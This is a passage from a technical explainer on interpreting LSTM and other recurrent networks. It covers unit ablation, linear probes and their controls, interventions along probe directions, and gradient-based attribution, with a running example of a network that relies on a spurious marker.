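Writing the label down lets the examiner count its failures. If the label is "high between quotation marks", the failures are the characters in new text where the cell is low inside quotations or high outside them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) automates a similar sequence for image networks. Removing each part of the method in turn showed that the verification step mattered most for label quality. The same steps work for directions, since *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats any scalar function of the input as a unit, including a weighted combination of neurons.

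### Feeding test signals to an isolated cell

*Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* tests LSTM cells the way engineers often test an unknown device, by feeding them standard signals. It takes each cell out of the trained network, keeping that cell's own input and recurrent weights, and feeds it a step (0 for the first half of the sequence and 1 for the second) and then a sine wave. For the step, it measures how far the output moves and how long it takes to settle. For the sine wave, it measures the amplitude and frequency of the response and its correlation with the input.

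The settling time depends mostly on the forget gate. If the gates and the candidate stay constant after the step, the memory moves 90% of the way to its final value in ln 0.1 / ln f time steps, where f is the forget gate's value. That is about 3 time steps for a forget gate of 0.5, 22 for 0.9 and 229 for 0.99.

The researchers expected cells with large responses to matter most, and their single-unit ablations broadly supported this. Switching off cells with larger responses tended to do more damage in the carbon dioxide and digit networks, and the responses correctly suggested that the protein network's cells would matter about equally. The comparison uses smoothed curves, so it is better evidence of a trend than of how particular cells rank.

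Another limitation is that an isolated cell no longer receives the outputs of other units, which help set its gates in the full network. The researchers acknowledge that a few basic signals can't capture everything an LSTM does. Because the measurements are unlabelled, they would show how quickly and strongly c1 responds, but not that it mixes the marker with the evidence.

### What to put in a unit's place

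To ablate a unit, the examiner has to put some other value in place of its normal value a(x). Three choices are common:

```
zero:      a(x) → 0
mean:      a(x) → the average of a over the data
resample:  a(x) → a(x'), where x' is another input drawn at random
```

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a unit's value does damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, so that the rest of the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects the unit's importance, so they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this method on the attention heads and larger blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. For the median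 component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampling, which means that most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from spoofing.

Whether zero or the mean does less damage as a replacement value depends on the network and the unit. Morcos and colleagues found that the mean did more damage than zero in their image classifiers. In an LSTM, zero has a natural meaning because it is the output of an empty cell or a closed output gate. But if a unit's output normally lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the rest of the network has never received a zero from it, and the mean is safer. It is best to try several replacement values. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation with values taken from an alternative input. All three gave the same overall pattern, but the values from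 the alternative input did the most damage because they supplied misleading information.

With an LSTM, the examiner must also decide whether to replace c or h, and at which steps. In the earlier three-step example, the cell's final output was 0.527. Setting c to zero after step 2 reduces that output to 0.045. Setting h to zero at steps 1 and 2 leaves it at 0.527, apart from any effect through the matrices R, because the memory is in c.

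The network may also rebuild a value that is replaced at only one step. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes this in transformers that run the same layers several times. When the researchers removed a concept's direction only in the second loop of a model called Ouro, all previously correct answers stayed correct because the later loops derived the content again. To rule this out in an LSTM, the examiner can repeat the replacement at every later step.

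### Switching off the cells of the example network

Setting c1 to zero at the last step leaves a score of 0.1(s − 0.5m), in which the marker has a minus sign. Setting c2 to zero instead leaves 0.9(s + 0.5m). Replacing both cells with their average, 0.1s, removes the direction c1 − c2 and gives a score of s.

| Removed | Score | Accuracy if the marker matches in 95% of cases | Accuracy if it matches in 5% |
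|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | s + 0.4m | 99% | 81% |
| c1 | 0.1s − 0.05m | 81% | 99% |
| c2 | 0.9s + 0.45m | 99% | 81% |
| Direction c1 − c2 | s | 100% | 100% |

Someone who looked only at accuracy on the usual test data would call c1 essential and c2 useless, and would learn nothing about the shortcut. Removing c1 reverses the marker's influence. Accuracy falls from 100% to 80% in cases where the marker agrees and rises from 80% to 100% where it disagrees. Removing c2 changes no predictions but slightly strengthens the shortcut, raising the marker's weight relative to the evidence from 0.4 to 0.5. Of the three removals, only removing the direction eliminates the shortcut.

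Removing c1 leaves the values of c2 unchanged. c2 worked against the marker all along, but c1 outweighed it, so removing c1 can make it seem as if c2 had taken over with the opposite rule. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many cases in which other parts of a language model seem to compensate for an ablation have a similar explanation. In four models, they located one or two neurons that carry much of a true-or-false verdict and gradually shifted their signal from normal to reversed. Of 81 directions later in the models, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the shift, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights, which oppose the signal in the intact model too.

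Ahmad and colleagues treat an ablation as one setting on a continuous scale. If the examiner keeps a fraction k of c1, the score in the example network is (0.9k + 0.1)s + (0.45k − 0.05)m. At k = 1/9, the marker's coefficient is zero and every prediction is right. Removing c1 entirely (k = 0) makes that coefficient negative, which reverses the marker's influence.

The replacement value matters here too. Positive and negative labels are equally common, so both cells average zero and mean ablation gives the same results as the table. If three quarters of the labels were positive, the mean of c1 would be high enough to make the network predict +1 every time. Resampling c1 reduces accuracy to 50%, because c1 is weighted so heavily that the prediction follows the sequence that supplied the new value. Deletion accounts for 18 points of that loss, and spoofing for the other 31. Resampling the direction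 c1 − c2 gives 90%, which is the intact network's accuracy when the marker is random. Resampling c2 still changes no prediction.

The examiner can read the marker's direction from the formulas for c1 and c2, but in a trained network has to estimate it from recordings. The comparison among clear positive cases gives differences of 1 in 10 × c1 and −1 in 10 × c2, which is exactly the direction c1 − c2. The more obvious method, subtracting the average values for m = −1 from those for m = +1 across all cases, fails. It gives differences of 2.55 and 0.55, a direction that consists mostly of evidence, and removing that direction leaves the network with an accuracy of 19%.

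### The sentiment neuron

The best-known claim about a single LSTM unit comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Then they fed it film reviews and trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's final cell state whether each review was positive or negative. The classifier gave one unit an unusually large weight. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews in the IMDB collection correctly, compared with 92.88% when the classifier used all 4,096 units.

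Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that this one unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), likewise stated that the unit contains "almost all of the sentiment signal". When the researchers held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews, the reviews were mostly positive or negative, respectively.

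The small difference shows that the other units add little to the sentiment neuron. That would also be true if they duplicated its information, so the inference doesn't hold. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by deleting the neuron from the classifier's inputs and retraining. Accuracy went from 92.3% to 91.8% on IMDB and from 91.8% to 91.9% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film reviews. The neuron alone scored 91.5% on IMDB and 88.5% on the Treebank.

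They then trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. A random 100 of the 4,096 units would include that neuron only about 2% of the time, so its presence can't explain the result, and the rest of the layer must hold plenty of information about sentiment.

Donnelly and Roegiest did not remove the unit from the language model itself. They retrained the classifier after each deletion, so it could shift to other units, which a finished network with fixed weights can't do. Their result shows that the information is redundant, but the generated reviews are still decent evidence that the network uses the unit when generating text. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the language model, they again found a strongly predictive unit, with the opposite sign, so such a unit isn't an accident of one training run.

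The same study found a weakness more relevant to detecting shortcuts. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Treebank review cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 52.2%, while a classifier that used the average cell state over the whole review stayed at about 89%. Neither measuring the sentiment neuron's accuracy nor ablating it had revealed that the final state depended so heavily on the last word.

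### Two units for grammatical number

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* tested units inside the finished network, without retraining anything. The model had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The researchers set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. They then checked whether the model still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, as in "the boy near the cars greets". Each combination of singular and plural nouns had 600 sentences. The two number units from the previous section are 776, which matters for plural subjects, and 988, which matters for singular ones:

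| Sentence beginning | Intact | Unit 776 removed | Unit 988 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10 percentage points. On natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. The researchers could have missed unit 988 if they hadn't also tested sentences constructed for the purpose.

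Removing unit 776 or unit 988 did little harm when the verb directly followed its subject. The researchers found out why by leaving out both units and predicting the subject's number from the rest of the network. This worked until the second noun, after which the prediction switched to that noun's number. Ten other units tracked the number of the most recent noun. Removing single units had not noticeably hurt accuracy on the easy sentences, but removing all ten, with or without 776 and 988, hurt it significantly more than removing a random group of the same size typically did, based on 1,000 such groups.

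The weights also support this account. Unit 1150, which is active from the subject to the verb, has unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and unusually strong negative connections to their input gates. While it is active, the number units therefore keep their stored values and block input from new nouns.

The researchers repeated the key findings with other random seeds. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) also found a very small set of specialized units in an Italian model. They predicted that, if so few units carry grammatical number over long distances, the network shouldn't be able to track two long-distance dependencies at once, as in "the boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers". The Italian model scored below chance on the inner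 verb of such sentences. Correctly predicting errors that nobody has yet observed is a much harder test of a unit's label than matching the unit's top activations.

### How far an ablation result reaches

When removing a unit lowers accuracy, the unit's content may be responsible, or the network may be sensitive to any disturbance at that point. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated these explanations in an image model that combines recurrent Mamba layers with attention. They replaced each block's output with its mean, and then applied a change of the same size with its channels shuffled. In the smallest version of the model, the real and shuffled changes lowered accuracy equally on average, to within 0.05 percentage points. In an ordinary vision transformer, the real changes lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than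 the shuffled ones, so the test can detect when content matters.

Removing units may also cause damage that isn't specific to one task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected the attention heads and blocks that mattered most for each of six language tasks. Removing a task's own set hurt that task more than removing another task's set did, but only by 0.7 points with one selection method and 5.4 points with the other. Sets of single neurons were far more specific to their task, but varied from one input to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the others. An examiner who has compared a unit with random units and with unrelated properties can conclude that the network uses it for this property on these data, but not that it is the only unit involved or that the property is all it carries.

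An ablation with no effect is much weaker evidence. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined a language model with a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing the unit's output changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. Kousar and Zia found that removing all the blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. An examiner who removes every unit of the clinic's LSTM one at a time and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the network ignores the hum.

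Testing every group is impractical because a layer of 128 units has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples. The examiner can instead remove units cumulatively in ranked order and compare each group with many random groups of the same size. In convolutional LSTMs, such as the Sokoban network, a channel is a natural group to remove. Useful groups may be small, at least in transformers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that neurons could account for a model's behaviour on grammatical agreement with considerably fewer elements than the other representations it tested.

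## Probing the hidden state for a suspected cue

Ablation requires the examiner to guess which units belong together. A probe does not, because it is trained to predict a chosen property, such as the presence of the hum, from all the units of a layer at once. If it succeeds on new recordings, the layer contains information about the hum, whether in one unit or spread over several.

For a yes-or-no property the usual probe is a logistic regression, and for a quantity it is a linear regression:

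```
P(hum)     = σ(w·h + b)
snow depth ≈ w·c + b
```

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the units, so the weights w define a direction. The examiner fits only w and b and keeps the network's own weights fixed.

### Choosing the property, the state and the step

Fitting a probe requires a known value of the property for every sequence, or for every step if the property changes within a sequence. The hospital site, the time of day and the depth of snow are all suitable if somebody recorded them. *Estimating the Conditional Forecast-Revision Scale in Sequential Models*, a 2026 paper, used a linear probe to estimate the typical size of forecast revisions from 32 gates, with an R² of up to 0.89. The average of the gates contained almost no information about it. But fitting the probe required the true typical size, which is unavailable in practice.

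Probing the cell state c tests whether a layer stores the cue, and probing the hidden state h tests whether later layers can read it at that step. A closed output gate can make the two states differ, as in the three-step example. In a network with several layers, each layer gets its own probe.

The time step at which the hidden state is probed also matters. Stepanik trained a separate probe for each of the 36 rounds of the game. Before the first move, the probe gave each of four possible levels a probability of about 0.25, as it should when there is no evidence yet. A probe that succeeded before the relevant input arrived would point to a leak in the data. Separate probes can also follow a memory that moves from one direction to another. A single probe for all steps can't do that, but *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses one because it gives the examiner one direction to test later.

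### Splitting the data by sequence

A hundred recordings of 200 steps each yield 20,000 hidden states, but only a hundred independent labels if the hum is either present throughout a recording or absent from it. When the examiner splits the states at random, almost every recording has states in both the training and the test half, so the probe can score well by recognising recordings instead of detecting the hum. This is easy with a layer of 128 units, because a linear classifier can fit any labelling of up to 129 points in general position in 128 dimensions. If each recording's states form a tight cluster, the probe could learn even labels assigned to the recordings at random.

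Each sequence should go entirely into either the probe's training set or its test set, and all recordings of the same patient should stay together. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question because the states within one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) fits probes to the LSTM of a simulated drone on 250 random seeds and tests them on 250 others.

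### Controls for what the probe can do by itself

Even with a clean split, a probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. For example, the property may be easy to read from the raw input. A probe on the audio would also detect the hum, so detecting it from h at the same moment is unsurprising. Detecting it from h long after the hum has stopped would be more informative.

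Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used this comparison on a convolutional LSTM that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, a linear probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always predicted "never" would look accurate. To avoid this, they used a score that counts each class equally. Probes on the cell state did far better than probes on the board itself. Since the agent sees the whole board, the gap means that the network had computed something that a linear probe couldn't compute from the board.

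The second comparison is an untrained network. An LSTM with random weights also mixes its inputs and carries them forward, so a probe can recover a good deal of information from its hidden state. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model built from bidirectional LSTMs. A linear probe labeled 97.2% of words correctly from the first layer, 96.6% from the second, and 96.3% from an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors.

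Hewitt and Liang's own contribution was a control task, which measures how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these assignments, so a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

```
selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task
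```

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it could memorise random tags almost as well as it predicted real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Shrinking such probes helped reliably, but dropout, a common way of restraining them, did not. The second layer was slightly less accurate than the first but had higher selectivity (the gap between accuracy on real and random tags), at 31.4. This suggests that probes on the first layer relied more on the identity of the word.

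*Inside the Loop* (2026) still uses this method, subtracting the accuracy of a probe fitted to shuffled labels and adding an untrained model as a further control. In the clinic, the examiner needs to assign the random labels to something that recurs in both halves of the data. If every patient reads one of forty set phrases, the examiner can give each phrase a random label. Giving patients random labels wouldn't work, because no patient appears in both halves, so the control accuracy would stay at chance for any probe.

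Selectivity guards against a probe that memorises, but not against one that reads a different property, which is the greater danger with a spurious cue. Suppose a network stores only the evidence s, not the marker. Since the marker agrees with the label in 95% of training cases, a probe that reads the sign of s predicts the marker with 95% accuracy. Coin-toss labels would give 50%, so the selectivity would be high, at 45 points. The examiner can expose the mistake by scoring only the cases where marker and label disagree, because this probe gets all of them wrong. It is better to fit and test the probe on data in which the marker is independent of the label.

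### A marker that the network stores but ignores

A real trace of the marker still may not affect the prediction. The example network's final layer weighs its two cells 0.9 and 0.1. If the weights were 0.5 and 0.5 instead, the score would be

```
score = 10 (0.5 h1 + 0.5 h2)
      ≈ 0.5 (s + 0.5m) + 0.5 (s − 0.5m)
      = s
```

The marker cancels, so the network is right in every case, however often the marker matches the label. But 10(c1 − c2) still equals m, so a probe with weights 10 and −10 recovers the marker exactly. The network with the shortcut has identical cells and differs only in the final layer, so no probe on these cells, however well controlled, can distinguish the two networks.

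Barez and colleagues note that activations can retain information from earlier processing that later processing doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such unused information in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, the parts of the representation for the objects contained the count, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

### Moving the state along the probe's direction

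To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, the examiner changes the state along the probe's direction and lets the network finish its computation. With v as w scaled to length 1, there are three common changes:

```
shift the reading by δ:       h' = h + δ w / (w·w)
swap in another sequence's:   h' = h + (v·h_other − v·h) v
remove the direction:         h' = h − (v·h) v
```

If the probe takes c as input, the examiner makes the same change to c. In the example network, w = (10, −10) and w·w = 200. Changing a marker from +1 to −1 means δ = −2, which lowers c1 by 0.1 and raises c2 by 0.1. With final weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the score falls by 0.8, as it would if the marker in the input had changed. If the final weights are equal, the score doesn't change.

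As with ablation, the change needs a comparison. *Refit the Probe* removed the probe's direction and, separately, 200 control directions. Removing the probe's direction did more damage than all 200 controls in every case. The paper warns, however, that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the network needs the property, because other directions may carry it too. Fitting a new probe after the removal shows whether any of the property is still readable.

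The direction itself can also be wrong, even when the probe is accurate. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why for linear regression. They split the activations into principal components, perpendicular directions whose values are uncorrelated across the data. For a component with values z and a property f, both centred on zero, the probe's weight is

```
weight = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)
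```

where n is the number of samples and λ the strength of a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Ordinary regression has λ = 0. Suppose f has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 10,000 independent samples. An irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.001 will have a chance covariance of about 0.00001 with f. Dividing by its variance of 0.000001 gives a weight of 10. A component with a variance of 1 and a real covariance of 0.9 gets a weight of only 0.9, so the probe's direction consists mostly of noise. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 0.001 and 0.89.

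The experiments fit this account. In a small transformer, the ordinary probe's prediction error was about 40 times smaller than the best ridge probe's, but its error when used to steer the network was about 110 times larger. In the language model Llama-2-7B, the researchers swapped the reading for one person's birth year with another's and checwhether the predicted decade followed. The error was 13.7 with the ordinary probe, the same as without a swap, 7.1 with the ridge probe, and 6.4 with a direction trained to change the output. The small transformer's data included every possible sequence, so chance covariance cannot be the whole explanation there.

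Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes the output follow the intended change most closely. This requires knowing the right output, and an examiner looking for a shortcut doesn't know how strongly the network ought to respond to the hum. A strong penalty also shifts the probe toward the evidence when the cue accompanies the label. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance with the property. On the example network's training data, they approach the ratio 1.27 to 0.27, the mostly-evidence direction that the earlier comparison of averages produced. A probe with those weights still identifies the marker in 96% of cases.

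An intervention along that direction would give a false alarm. Moving the state by 0.1 along it changes the score by 0.59 in the equal-weights network, which ignores the marker. The same move along the true marker direction in the network with the shortcut changes the score by 0.57. A ridge probe fitted on data where the marker is random finds the true direction at any penalty, because the marker no longer covaries with the evidence. Balancing the data therefore matters as much for the intervention as for the accuracy.

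Some probes find information that the network uses. Bush and colleagues altered the Sokoban agent's cell states along the directions their probes had learned and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out different plans. Other probes rely on a mixture of features that affect the model's output and features that matter less to it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features, to compare the features a probe relied on with those the model's output was sensitive to. Removing features in both groups flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

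### Snow and soil moisture in river models

Hydrologists have looked for physical quantities in LSTMs that predict river flow from the weather. A model that predicts a spring flood for the right reason should keep track of winter snowfall, even though snow depth is not one of its inputs.

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained one LSTM with ten units for a snowy river basin and another for a basin without snow. Several individual cells had average correlations above 0.5 with the amounts of water in the snow, the upper soil and the lower soil. The value of one "snow cell" increased when precipitation fell in freezing weather and decreased as temperatures rose.

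The values for the stores came from a conventional hydrological model because the dataset had no measurements of them. The researchers call the correlations hard to interpret in detail and cannot explain why the correlation with groundwater was stronger in the basin where groundwater contributes less to the flow. Also, two quantities that follow the seasons will correlate even if neither represents the other.

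*Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports similar cells in an LSTM trained on 120 years of simulated data. The agreement was "not very high", and the best snow cell declined more gradually than the snow did. Adding separate LSTMs that predicted snow and soil water reduced the test error for river flow from 0.72 to 0.50, so the plain LSTM probably represented snow and soil water incompletely.

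Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, applied a linear probe to the whole cell state rather than examining single cells, noting that an LSTM could represent a store of water as the difference between two cells. They trained one LSTM with 64 units on 669 British catchments, the areas that drain into a given river. The probe's targets came from ERA5-Land, a dataset that reconstructs land conditions with a physical model. The median correlation with these targets was 0.85 for the top layer of soil, 0.90 and 0.89 for the two below it, and 0.77 for the deepest. For snow it was 0.84, across 33 snowy catchments. They interpret this as 84% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.84 corresponds to 71%.

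Two controls show how much of the soil result is specific. In one, the probe had to predict the soil moisture of one catchment from the LSTM's states for another. In the other, the researchers shifted the data by 180 days. The unaltered correlations in this comparison differ slightly from the figures above:

| Soil depth | Unaltered | Another catchment's states | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
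| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

For the top layer, the unaltered correlation corresponds to 77% of the variance and the wrong-catchment correlation to 52%. About two thirds of the apparent success therefore comes from weather and seasons that British catchments share. The rest is good evidence that the layer holds information about the particular catchment. But neither control tests whether an untrained LSTM would do as well. It might, because soil moisture depends heavily on recent rain and evaporation, and even a random cell with a slow forget gate keeps a fading sum of past weather.

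The linear probe followed the rise and fall of soil moisture but missed each catchment's average level. A nonlinear probe did much better on the averages, which Lees and colleagues took as a sign that the cell state contains them. But the LSTM receives fixed descriptions of each catchment, so a flexible probe could have identified the catchments and memorised their averages. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would test this by assigning each catchment a random average and checking whether the probe learns the random averages as well as the real ones.

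Lees and colleagues conclude that the LSTM gets "the right results for physically plausible reasons". Their probes support a weaker claim, that the cell state contains information about soil moisture and snow. They did not change the state along the probes' directions to see whether the predicted flow responded, so they haven't shown that the LSTM uses this information. A model whose state contains information about snow may still respond unrealistically to snow. In *HydroTuring* (2026), a released LSTM for flood forecasting failed a test that changed snowfall to rain.

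The snow study also contains a false negative. When the researchers fitted the snow probe on all 669 catchments, every weight went to zero, even though they had read snow from the same LSTM at 0.84. Snow mattered in so few catchments that the penalty on the weights exceeded the gain from predicting it. A probe could miss a cue that occurs in 5% of a clinic's recordings for the same reason.

### Memories that a linear probe misses

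A probe can also fail because the network stores the property in a form the probe can't read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of thirty, and then repeat them. In large GRUs, each position in the sequence had its own directions in the hidden state, as the researchers expected. Small GRUs used the same directions for every position and marked the position by magnitude, with earlier symbols stored at a larger scale.

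A single unit is enough to see how this works. Let each symbol be +1 or −1, and let each position have 0.4 times the scale of the one before:

```
h = x1 + 0.4 x2 + 0.16 x3
```

The sequence +1, −1, +1 gives h = 0.76. Because h is positive, the first symbol is +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second is −1. Adding 0.4 gives 0.16, so the third is +1. This procedure recovers all eight possible sequences. A linear probe has only one threshold on h, and at best it identifies the first symbol correctly in 100% of sequences, the second in 75% and the third in 62.5%.

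The GRUs do the same with vectors. The network receives each symbol it outputs as its next input and can subtract it, which uncovers the symbol underneath. The researchers call these "onion representations". The scheme saves space because thirty symbols at nine positions would otherwise need 270 separate directions, and the small GRUs had only 48 or 64 units.

With 64 units, the GRU repeated 97% of sequences without a mistake, but a linear probe recovered the whole sequence in only 1% of cases and a nonlinear one in 4%. A probe designed to remove one layer at a time recovered 97%. Interventions that replaced a symbol by changing a linear subspace likewise practically never worked, while those that added the difference between two symbols at the right scale worked in 87% of cases. With 1,024 units, the linear probe was right 99% of the time and the linear interventions always worked.

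Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can learn such memories too, but they tested only GRUs, on a simple task, and the effect appeared only in small models. The form of these memories may also vary. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) examined a recurrent network that repeats English words and found that a "spiral" model described its states better than the onion model or separate subspaces. The nonlinear probe's 4% is the most worrying number for examiners, because they usually switch to a more flexible probe when a linear one fails.

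### What a positive and a negative result license

If a probe beats its controls on held-out sequences in which the cue is independent of the label, the examiner can say that the state contains the cue at that step. Only an intervention supports the claim that the network uses it. A positive result is better treated as a direction to test than as a reason to reject the network, since that rule would also reject the equal-weights version of the example, which makes no mistakes.

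A negative result shows only that this type of probe did not find the cue in this state with these data. How strongly it suggests that the cue is absent depends on whether the probe would have found the cue if it were there. To check this, the examiner can train a copy of the network to report the hum as well as the diagnosis, then run the same probe on the copy with the same small number of examples. If the probe misses the hum there too, its failure on the original network is very weak evidence that the hum is absent.

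A probe that works under one condition may fail under another because the LSTM has lost the information, or because it now holds the information in a different form. The drone study compared normal flights with flights in which something else had temporarily taken control. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers fitted a separate probe to the interrupted flights. An examiner who takes a hum probe from one hospital to another should likewise fit a new probe at the second hospital before concluding that the network there no longer registers the hum.

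A negative probe result also does not rule out an effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability* reports that in the middle layers of its counting transformers, probes recovered little of the count from the objects' representations, but replacing those representations changed the model's answer.

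## Tracing a prediction back to earlier inputs

Attribution divides a prediction's score among the inputs at each step. Unlike probing, which tests the network's state for a chosen property, it doesn't require the examiner to name a cue in advance. In the example network, a faint positive case with an agreeing marker scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the marker supplies 0.4 of that, or 57%. In a clear case, the marker supplies the same 0.4 out of 1.4, or 29%.

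If both contributions have the same sign and the marker's share is above half, reversing the marker reverses the prediction. This happens in the faint case (0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1) but not in the clear one. Percentages stop making sense when the contributions have opposite signs, so it is safer to report the signed amounts. For example, in a faint positive case with a disagreeing marker, the evidence contributes 0.3 and the marker −0.4, so the marker's "share" of the −0.1 score is 400%.

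Attribution can also distinguish the two networks that no probe on the cells could tell apart. The marker's attribution is 0.4 when the final weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when they are equal.

### Gradient times input

The cheapest method multiplies each input by the derivative of the score with respect to that input:

```
attribution of x_i = x_i × ∂score/∂x_i
```

In the example network, the derivatives are 1 and 0.4, which gives the 0.3 and 0.4 above. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass. If the input at each step is a vector, such as one representing a word, the examiner adds up the attributions of its coordinates.

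The result is exact only when the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a hum raises a cell's memory to 3. The squashed memory is tanh(3) = 0.995, close to its maximum of 1. But the slope of tanh at 3 is only 0.0099, so the gradient times the value is 0.03, and the hum gets almost no attribution.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input, the baseline x′, to the actual input x:

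```
IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα
```

F is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For the saturated cell, with a baseline of zero, the hum is attributed the full 0.995.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over N points on the line. For the saturated cell, 20 points give 0.921 and 300 give 0.990. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system. They advise comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′) and adding points if the two differ.

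The baseline matters more than the number of points. These are the attributions for the same faint positive case from three baselines:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Evidence | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0, m = 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Same evidence, opposite marker | −0.1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Average positive case (s = 0.86, m = 0.9) | 1.22 | −0.56 | 0.04 |

All three rows are correct, but they use different baselines. The last row compares the case with typical positive cases, nearly all of which also have the marker, so the shortcut almost disappears from the result. An examiner who used an average patient's recording as the baseline would make this mistake with the hum. The second row isolates the marker, but only someone who already suspected the marker would choose that baseline.

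A baseline can also be a random draw from many recordings. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the attributions then add up to the score minus the average score of the baselines. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every word vector to zero, which works even though no real text is represented that way. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) had trouble getting sensible attributions for an LSTM that classified reviews. After much experimenting and advice from the method's inventors, they used a row of full stops as the baseline and rescaled each review's scores. Numerical problems still made about 6% of the results on one dataset unusable.

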